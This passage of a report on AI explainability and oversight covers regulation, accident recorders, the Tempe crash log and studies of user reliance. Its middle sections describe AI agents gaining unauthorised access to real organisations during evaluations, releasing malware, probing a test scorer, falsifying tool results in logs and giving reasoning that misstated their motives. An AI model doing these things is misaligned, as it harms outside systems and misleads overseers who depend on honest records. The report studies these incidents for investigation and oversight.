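| Existing debt | 12 | 15 | 21 |

Compared with people who barely qualified, the applicant lost most on time in the current job, with a gap of 13 points. Compared with all applicants, the largest gap was 9 points, for existing debt. Both answers are accurate, but the first is more useful to someone who wants to be approved next time. Shapley values also depend on a baseline, and the lender does not have to say in the notice which one it used.

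The rule also requires less than the European judgment. A lender can give "length of employment" as a reason without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. Such notices are cheap to produce and easy to read, but the applicant may not learn how long they needed to have been employed.

### Can anyone verify that a system complies?

One objection to texts such as EASA's and the AI Act is that they are too abstract to verify. Words like "clear", "relevant" and "meaningful" set no threshold, so two inspectors could reach opposite conclusions about the same explanation. The preamble to the EU's 2026 regulation gives this objection some support, because it cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Developers evidently needed something more exact than the Act to work from.

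The right explanation depends on the context, so a law that fixed its form would often require the wrong one. A limit of 20 words might suit a pilot during an approach, but it would be far too short for an accident investigator. EASA says in its 2026 conference paper that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. Köhl and colleagues likewise included the target group and the context in their 2019 definition of explainability.

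Both points are sound, and they conflict less than they seem to, because a requirement can be general in the law and exact in the documents for a particular product. EASA's objectives already move in this direction by requiring developers to state who needs an explanation, what it should explain and when it is needed. For clarity and timing, developers could set thresholds like those suggested earlier for the roadworks system. The table gives invented examples of tests for other requirements.

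| General requirement | Possible test for one system |
|---|---|
| The explanation helps the deployer interpret the output (Article 13) | Bank staff can tell which of ten scores the model is unsure about |
| It describes what was actually applied (C-203/22) | Rerunning the model with the stated change produces the stated result |
| The reasons are specific and true (Regulation B) | Each reason matches a factor that lowered the applicant's score |

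Developers who write their own tests can make them too easy, so the authority has to approve the thresholds as well as the results, and it needs staff who can judge both. EASA's conference paper recommends that authorities ask what expertise, documents and access they need, and which evidence they can review directly.

The American rule is the most concrete of these texts, but its exact wording does not make every requirement easy to check. An inspector can quickly check deadlines and spot vague reasons from the notices alone. To find out whether the reasons are true, the inspector also needs the applicants' data and the version of the scoring model that made the decisions. Checking EASA's validity objective would also require access to the system itself.

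## What do investigators need after an accident or incident?

An accident happens only once, so investigators depend on what the system recorded at the time. They first reconstruct, in order, what information the system received, what it did and what the people using it did. To establish why the accident happened, they also need to know how the developers designed the software to respond, and they often have to test what it would have done if something had been different. Even a complete record can leave the cause unclear or point to the wrong one.

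### What a recorder has to keep

Most of EASA's objectives for explaining AI in aviation concern approval and everyday use, but EXP-09 covers recording. Under this objective, the developer should provide a way to record and retrieve the data needed to explain afterwards how the system behaved and interacted with the user. Recording should start automatically, no later than the system does, and continue until the system stops.

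For accidents, EASA wants enough data to reconstruct the exact sequence of inputs and outputs, spot unexpected behaviour, and identify moments when cooperation between the system and the user broke down. Identifying those moments may require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation. If an assistant recommended one airport and the crew flew to another, the assistant's inputs and outputs alone would not show whether the crew had rejected the advice or never noticed it.

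Investigators must also be able to read the data later. For an aircraft, this requires a crash-resistant memory that keeps its contents for long periods without power, a way to find that memory, and tools that convert the raw data into a form people can analyse. Airlines and manufacturers also record data routinely, for example to check whether a system's inputs are drifting away from what the developer assumed, but this routine recording does not require a crash-protected device.

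Cars have a narrower rule, UN Regulation 157 (UN, 2021), which covers automated lane-keeping systems. These systems steer a car and control its speed for long periods without further commands from the driver. Each car with such a system must have a recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving. It logs events such as the driver switching the system on or off, a request for the driver to take over, an emergency manoeuvre and a collision. Every entry has a date and time, and investigators must be able to tell which software version was running. The data must survive a severe impact and remain readable through a standard connection.

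This record can establish whether the driver or the software was in control at a given moment. It does not include what the software perceived, so it would seldom explain why the car drove as it did. According to UN minutes on the website GlobalAutoRegs, the responsible working party agreed that the data could be used to settle liability, but that this was not the main purpose. The regulation also lacks harmonised rules on data availability, access and retrieval. OICA, the international carmakers' association, raised this gap in *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022). *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) describes work on the recorder's data for a planned UN regulation on automated driving in general.

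*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) argues that robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant data about the machine's internal state. Investigators need the internal data because a robot that never detected a person may move in exactly the same way as one that detected the person but predicted their path incorrectly.

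Article 12 of the EU's AI Act is far less specific. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor performance. The article specifies which data to record only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It applies from the same dates as Article 13. Related articles generally require providers and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. That may be too short, since Anthropic did not find one incident from January 2026 until August.

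### The log of the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph while one employee supervised from the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, built a timeline from data that Uber supplied.

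| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
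| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

When the radar first detected the woman, the car was more than 100 metres from the point of impact. By a rough calculation, it could have stopped in about 40 metres without exceeding the software's limits on braking.

The system failed to brake because, as the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains, its software disregarded the object's earlier positions whenever the classification changed, so it could not use them to work out that the object was moving steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary and assumed that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes. For more than four seconds, it therefore predicted that the woman would stay out of the car's way.

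The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding it would have taken harder braking than the design allowed. The software then delayed its response for one second, which Uber had designed it to do so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. It gave the operator no warning during this second. With 0.2 seconds left, the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

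The log was useful because it included the software's intermediate results. A recorder like the one in Regulation 157 would have shown that the system was on, that the operator took the wheel at the last moment and that a collision followed. A record of sensor inputs and driving commands would have shown an approaching object and no braking. To recover the intermediate results from that record, investigators would have had to run the same software version on the same inputs.

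### What the Tempe log left out

The timeline shows that the predicted path kept changing, but the NTSB needed information about the design to explain why. It also relied on Uber to explain the one-second delay. A senior manager from Uber's group and a director from Volvo were on the NTSB team for the technical report. This arrangement gives investigators expertise they would otherwise lack, but makes them depend on companies whose conduct they are examining.

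It is less clear why the software classified a pedestrian as a vehicle or a bicycle. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. This explanation seems incomplete, because the same design could predict such a crossing for anyone it consistently classified as a pedestrian. The published timeline does not show which features of the sensor data led to each classification.

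The driving log showed nothing about the operator except that she began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. To find out why she had not intervened sooner, the NTSB needed other records. Video from inside the car showed that she had looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before impact and back up about one second before it. Phone records showed that she had been streaming a television show.

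Video can mislead too. In the front-camera recordings, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before the crash. Investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better there than in the dashboard video. Someone who relied on that video might have concluded that even an attentive operator had little chance of avoiding the crash.

Uber's system had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while the car drove itself. To test whether that braking might have prevented the woman's death, Volvo simulated 20 variations of her movements with it switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

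Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a later version of its software, which kept an object's history when its classification changed. Uber reported that this version would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version also contained other changes, so the result does not isolate the effect of the lost history.

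The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also named contributing factors, including Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. Uber had stopped sending a second operator in each car and rarely checked the recordings of the one who remained. Engineers could repair the software using the driving log and the design, but they could not have learned about these failings from either.

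### When the record includes stated reasons

The reasoning text in an AI agent's trace seems to explain why the agent acted as it did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) described cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during exercises against fictional targets. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

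Anthropic changed its explanation of the three incidents, though its account of what had happened barely changed. It first judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that runs a model in a test. It based this partly on the reasoning text, in which the models regularly called the internet a simulation. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic wrote that it had been wrong to treat Claude's own statements as sufficient evidence of its beliefs.

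The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5, which released malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic tested whether the model could recognise signs of the real internet by showing separate copies of it each tool result from the run, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its actions and described the results as part of a simulation in 72%. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated because Anthropic asked the copies directly, whereas the original model had to raise the question itself.

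Asking the model afterwards did not settle the matter. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. Readings of its internal activity were also inconclusive. For 19% of the actions in which the text called the environment simulated, a verbal description of the internal activity indicated that the environment was real, but such descriptions often contain invented details.

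### Running the situation again

Anthropic also tested the models' stated reasons by editing the traces and rerunning the models many times from chosen points, as engineers do to find faults in an agent. If a model acted because it believed the systems were simulated, it should have stopped when shown evidence that they were real.

| Model and starting point | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, before committing to its plan | Stronger evidence that the systems were real | Said they might be real in 88% of runs, up from 11%, but went outside the test environment in about 45% either way |
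| Mythos 5 | A message stating outright that the system was real | None continued by the original route, but 22% looked for a simulated alternative |
| Mythos 5, near harmful actions | A reminder of which systems were part of the task | 90% stopped if the reminder came last, 40% if it came three turns earlier, none without it |
| Research model, on recognising a real company | None | 5.5% stopped within ten actions |
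| Research model, same point | An invented company name | None stopped |
| Research model, same point | A sentence in its reasoning saying the situation was real | All stopped |

The stronger evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote but had no clear effect on its actions. Belief in a simulation therefore can't fully explain its behavior, although its reasoning text presented it as the full explanation. As in the hint experiments, the model's stated reason was a poor guide to what influenced it. The belief probably had some influence, since the model abandoned its original route when a message left no doubt that the system was real. A model may also write that a system might be real while still treating this as unlikely. The results for the reminder suggest that the model's own recent activity also led it to continue.

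In the original trace, the research model recognised that it was attacking a real company and stopped without prompting. Anthropic cited this in July as a reason for cautious optimism. The trace was accurate, but the new runs showed that this outcome was unusual.

The model would have had more chances to stop later. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance, the probability of stopping within *n* stretches would be:

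P = 1 − 0.945ⁿ

This passes one half at *n* = 13, or 130 actions. But if the same tendency governed every decision, the model might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

One stated reason had better support. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often, so its mistaken assumption about permission seems to have contributed to what it did.

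These experiments cannot recreate the original events exactly. In the longer ones, a Claude model simulated the responses of the outside systems. Every new run also began with the earlier part of the trace, in which the model may already have been misbehaving. Language models graded the results, so Anthropic has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

Anthropic nevertheless says that in practice it trusts reasoning text and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This preference is surprising after the July mistake. One type of automated monitor that Anthropic tested made the same mistake and would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it concluded from the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated.

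The experiments show which changes affected the models' behaviour, but not how the models came to behave that way. Anthropic looked for the source of the biased reasoning in its training data and earlier models but found no definitive root cause.

### An outside investigation at OpenAI

Also in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* reconstructs the incident, and outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings. OpenAI also invited two METR employees and one from Redwood Research to investigate. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report. Their report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37, according to Fortune's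 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The three researchers spent six days on site over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The original plan was two days, but OpenAI invited them back to fill gaps in the data. OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the traces the researchers read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded related misbehaviour during training since May, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and how training had produced the behaviour.

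OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning text, so the researchers paraphrased others. It also cut some details of how the main model was trained and used. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. It admits that its editorial decisions took into account the risk that companies would be discouraged from inviting investigators in future. The NTSB has legal powers to obtain evidence, so it depends less on companies' goodwill.

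The evidence consisted of about 1,300 traces and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. Most traces were missing a small amount of activity. They also had no times for individual actions, so the researchers had to estimate them. In about 7% of the traces, agents had falsified some of the recorded tool results. All the cases METR found were obvious, small-scale tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. Flight recorders can be damaged, but investigators don't normally have to ask whether the aircraft altered its own data. Agents therefore need a recorder they cannot access. EASA already notes that it is often preferable to send the data to a dedicated recording system.

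The traces were also too long for three people to read, so the researchers had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, do most of the analysis. These copies overlooked data, reported differences between datasets that did not exist, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose trace they were reading. METR found no specific case of the copies lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

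METR could still reconstruct the main events in detail. It estimates that about 1,200 agents communicated with one another and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their motive is less certain. In July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that the agents had broken in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would check whether they had solved their tasks in the permitted way, although METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

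This conclusion rests on the agents' messages and reasoning text, and METR could not test it as Anthropic had tested its models' stated reasons. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that METR could not run, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. Investigators need a preserved copy that they can run in isolation, with the settings and tools it had at the time, even though it is sensible to switch off a model that has attacked another company. When Anthropic first discussed an independent review of its own incidents with METR, the plan included access to run the models involved. The agreement Anthropic had signed by September gave METR an initial eight weeks, with traces from outside the period of the incidents and permission for employees to share confidential information.

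## Do explanations help end users rely on a system correctly?

End users rely on a system correctly if they follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. An explanation helps only if it makes right and wrong outputs easier to tell apart. Many studies instead measure how much users trust the system or how often they accept its advice, but a persuasive explanation can raise both and still lead to worse decisions.

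### Measuring correct reliance

Researchers can measure reliance by having people make a decision, showing them the AI's advice and letting them change their minds. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes:

| First decision | AI's advice | Person keeps the decision | Person switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

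If people already agreed with the advice, their final decision does not show whether they relied on it. Many experiments don't record a decision before showing the advice. They measure overreliance as the share of wrong advice that people agree with, as *From Text to Trust* (2025) does. This also counts cases where people would have made the same mistake alone, so the figure means little without a comparison group.

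Explanations can increase trust but reduce accuracy. In an invented example, a bank's software advises an employee on 100 loan applications, and its advice is right for 80 of them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong advice overruled | 12 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Advice followed in total | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 84 of 100 | 82 of 100 |

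With explanations, the employee follows the software more often but makes two more mistakes. For yes-or-no decisions, the joint accuracy of a person and a system is:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

The explanations raised the share of right advice that the person followed from 90% to 95%, which gained four correct decisions. But they also raised the share of wrong advice that the person followed from 40% to 70%, which lost six.

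If the software were right 95% of the time, the same change in behaviour would raise joint accuracy from 88.5% to about 91.8%. The employee would still have become worse at catching mistakes, and the software alone would be more accurate than the two together. Researchers who reported only joint accuracy could mistake this for a success.

### Explanations that persuade

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight earlier studies in which people received advice from an AI, with explanations, and made the final decision. In all eight, the AI would have done better alone.

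One of the eight studies asked anaesthetists to predict whether a patient's blood oxygen would fall too low. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of patients by risk, they scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with an AI's predictions and explanations. The AI alone scored 0.81. The AI helped the doctors, but these figures do not show whether the explanations added anything to the predictions.

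In their own experiments, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that people would gain little accuracy by always following it. The 1,626 participants, recruited online, either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words, and for logic questions it was a short written argument.

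On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people working alone 82%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw an explanation reached 88%, which was not significantly different, and explanations did not significantly improve results on the other two tasks either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

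Better explanations did not solve the problem. For the reviews, one of the researchers hand-picked convincing phrases, and people who saw these were no more accurate than those who saw phrases the software chose. The book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and become more careful.

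If people accept explanations without examining them, an interface could make them think first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this by asking 199 people to look at pictures of meals, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

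| | No AI | Explained advice shown immediately | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Designs that made people think first reduced overreliance by a quarter, but people using them still did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Their accuracy over all questions hardly changed, so they probably rejected some good advice as well. They also found these designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted the system more tended to do worse.

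Everyone who received advice in this experiment also received explanations, so the fall from 49% to 8% shows the harm that wrong advice can do, but not how much the explanations added to it.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

People may over-rely on a system because they choose to save effort. In many experiments, checking the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, so people may reasonably decide not to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people.

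Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation highlighted a route from the start to the suggested exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

The highlighted route made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, which people could solve without much effort. In the largest mazes, of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance and increased accuracy. Following a coloured line through a maze that size is much faster than solving it alone.

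When the researchers instead wrote the route out as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people overrelied about as much as those with no explanation. The list contained the same information, but people had to trace each step on the maze themselves. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to 0%. Only 15 people saw this version, but the result suggests that people rarely follow advice they know to be wrong.

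The stakes mattered too. People overrelied less when each correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

These results explain much of the disagreement between studies, but mazes are unusually favourable to explanations because a route is a complete solution that people can check for themselves. A list of attribution scores shows which inputs influenced a loan model's prediction, but not whether the applicant will repay, so even a perfectly faithful explanation may give the user no way to detect a wrong prediction. The blue line is also a special case, because software that can detect an illegal route should not recommend it.

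People may still trust advice when its explanation is visibly flawed. According to earlier research summarised in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people who see a right answer with a flawed explanation tend to find some way to reconcile the two. They are more likely to question the answer when a picture and a text explain it in conflicting ways. People need to know the subject to recognise a bad reason, and non-experts are more prone to overreliance.

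Language models can make explanations easier to read without necessarily making an AI's advice easier to check. *From Text to Trust* added analyses written by a language model to an AI's predictions about people's income and about whether defendants would reoffend. The analyses did not significantly change participants' accuracy or their reliance on the AI, whether they appeared all at once or one after another.

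*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) compared a dashboard of explanations with a chat assistant that could explain the AI's advice. Both made people follow the AI more often, but neither significantly improved accuracy. Users of the chat assistant were better at switching to the AI's answer when their own was wrong. But with either interface, people were worse at keeping a right answer when the AI contradicted it.

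### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. To compare experiments with different measures, researchers often convert each result to a standardised difference called Hedges' *g*. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it is:

g = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

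Results depended much more on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, people made its results worse (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from a single experiment illustrate this:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

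Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That would be one reason explanations often fail, since people most need advice on tasks they find difficult, where they are least able to judge the AI's reasons.

The newest meta-analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI, such as language models. AI agents found the studies and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. Overall, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but in the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35).

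In this comparison, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. This is weaker support than it seems, because people who simply follow a more accurate AI will also do better than they would alone. The researchers also did not randomly assign explanations across the 420 papers, so experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

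Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with better results on both measures. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports broadly similar results. On visual reasoning tasks, most of the improvement came from the AI's prediction, and the additional forms of support did not differ significantly. A policy calculated afterwards that automated selected cases performed better. If a system can identify the cases it handles reliably, automating those cases may therefore help more than explaining every case.

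### Feeling informed and being informed

Users often like explanations that do not improve their decisions. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer reviews, 70% of people found the AI's help useful when it came with hand-picked explanations that also supported the other answer when the AI was unsure, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. The two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

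People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, and Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence for this. If it were always true, even an explanation with no usable content should increase overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested something close to such an explanation when they gave people written directions through a maze, since few people would trace a long list of turns. People who received the directions did not accept more wrong answers than people with no explanation. However, the researchers had deliberately removed interface features that might encourage trust, so the effect may be stronger in commercial products.

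Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested both how well people felt they understood and how well they actually did, in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained four programs to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. They then showed 100 people a moment from a game with an explanation of the program's decision, and asked which goal the program was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

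| Explanation | Correct answers | Average rating of own understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of future rewards, in words and a chart | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Heat map of what influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but with the sentence they were right only about half as often. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on the sentence, they were right 20.8% of the time. The forecast seemed the hardest to understand but led to the second-best results. It helped mostly with the program whose goal was to lose a life, because only that program predicted negative rewards.

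The heat map consistently misled people. The most popular answer was wrong for each of the four goals, probably because people associated different parts of the screen with each goal than the program did. This was a hard test for heat maps and descriptions of the next action, which are not designed to reveal long-term goals. But users could not tell that from the explanation or from how confident they felt. A developer who asked only whether users felt they understood would have rated the sentence and the video about equally.

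Each person answered only four questions per type of explanation, and several said the explanations or the task confused them, so the exact percentages matter less than the weak link between confidence and accuracy. Towers and colleagues note that two earlier studies with other tasks also found poor performance with high confidence.

### People who oversee AI as part of their job

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, but people who oversee AI at work have to stay attentive for months, often checking the system's decisions for mistakes.

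Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops with 12 people who had graded university work in computer science or psychology. Each had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the AI's. They soon found that this saved no time, and many felt frustrated or useless.

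The participants then designed interfaces on paper. They wanted to see how reliable the AI was on each type of question and which parts of an answer had determined the grade. They also wanted help choosing which answers to check, such as filters for unusual answers or a separate list of students close to failing. Some left out the "accept" button for individual answers, because it would have encouraged them to regrade everything. Several wanted the AI to behave like a colleague, which might make the work more pleasant but could also bias their judgement.

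Faas and colleagues turned these ideas into 12 design considerations on topics such as variety, feedback and contact with other people. They did not test in the workshops whether an interface built this way would help anyone find more errors.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a statistics course for three months. Besides teaching, the tutors reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant and commented on the assistant's behaviour. They found the reviewing repetitive, missed contact with the students and could not tell whether their comments had any effect.

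In the ninth week, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors, send messages to students and receive feedback on their comments. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' earlier comments. The tutors particularly valued the filter, which let them choose more interesting conversations, and the sharing page. Most felt more competent afterwards, but they still doubted that their work mattered.

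Some of the tutors' difficulties were unrelated to the interface. Nobody had decided exactly how the assistant should behave, so tutors gave contradictory comments, and one noticed that they had criticised in one conversation what had seemed right in another. An interface can show such disagreements, but the people responsible for the system have to settle them. Overseers also need to see that their corrections change something, so the organisation has to act on them regularly.

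Some tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers. Faas and colleagues warn that this could weaken oversight, because people who form their judgement from a system's answers are less able to judge it independently. The study covered only eight tutors and about three weeks of the new interface, and it did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught. It is therefore better evidence about what makes such work unpleasant than about what makes it effective.

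### Showing evidence for more than one answer

Most explanations justify the answer the system has already recommended. Miller, who argues that why-questions are contrastive, has proposed an alternative called evaluative AI. The system would present evidence for and against each option the user is considering, instead of recommending one. A bank employee would see the evidence for granting a loan and for refusing it, and would have to weigh the two.

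Bansal and colleagues tested a partial version, in which the AI still recommended an answer but highlighted words for and against it. If it recommended "positive", for example, it also highlighted the most negative part of the review. In a pilot study, people who saw both sides were less likely to follow wrong advice than people who saw only the supporting words, but they also benefited less from correct advice. In the main experiment, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two designs, and fewer people found the two-sided explanations useful.

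The researchers also tried showing the case for the other answer only when the AI's confidence was low (below about 89% for the reviews). People then followed its low-confidence recommendations less often, as intended, but accuracy still did not improve significantly. Users who doubt the AI's answer still have to find the right one.

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* tested an "evaluative" version of its chat assistant. People who used it did not differ significantly in trust or correct reliance from people who used the ordinary chat.

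These results are discouraging, but the two-sided highlights did not test Miller's central idea of withholding the recommendation. A fair test would compare people who see only the evidence with people who see a recommendation and its confidence, and would report results separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. The result would probably depend on the task. Someone who can identify birds better than the AI might make good use of evidence on both sides, while someone trying to detect fake hotel reviews, at which people are barely better than chance, might do worse without the recommendation.

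## Must an explanation lose accuracy to become usable?

The car in the earlier examples brakes if it detects an obstacle and either the speed is high or the road is wet. Drivers would find it easier to remember a shorter rule, that the car brakes when it detects an obstacle. The short rule is right in seven of the eight possible cases. It is wrong when the car detects an obstacle at low speed on a dry road, because the car then does not brake.

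How much this matters depends on where the car drives. If *p* is the share of driving that falls into the one bad case, then:

accuracy of the short rule = 1 − p

The short rule is wrong in one of the eight cases, and *p* is how often that case occurs. When all eight cases are equally common, *p* is 1/8 and the short rule is right 87.5% of the time. For a delivery van that spends 60% of its time in that case, driving slowly past obstacles in a dry yard, the short rule is right only 40% of the time. The full rule is always right but has three conditions.

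A statement can also be short because it doesn't cover every case. "It never brakes without an obstacle" mentions only the obstacle, as the short rule does, but unlike that rule it is never wrong. It leaves open whether the system brakes when there is an obstacle.

| Statement | Cases for which it gives an answer | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| It brakes when it detects an obstacle, and not otherwise | 8 | 1 |
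| It never brakes without an obstacle | 4 | 0 |
| It always brakes for an obstacle at high speed | 2 | 0 |
| The full rule | 8 | 0 |

The second statement lacks completeness. A van driver who knows only that statement cannot predict what the van will do in the yard, and so has a reason to stay alert. The short rule lacks fidelity, because a driver who believes it expects the van to brake when it won't. The boundary between these two faults depends partly on the reader. "It brakes for obstacles at high speed" is true, but someone who takes it to mean "only at high speed" will be wrong about wet roads.

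### Making an explanation less accurate

To measure how inaccuracy affects understanding, researchers have to vary it while keeping everything else the same. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 200 people and a simulated AI that sorted jagged line charts into two classes. A chart's class depended on whether it contained an added peak or an added valley, which sat among random ups and downs of similar size. A heat map showed where to look. Depending on the group, 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted stretch covered the right part of the chart. The highlighting otherwise looked the same.

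People practised on 20 charts with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Accuracy of the heat map | Correct predictions | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

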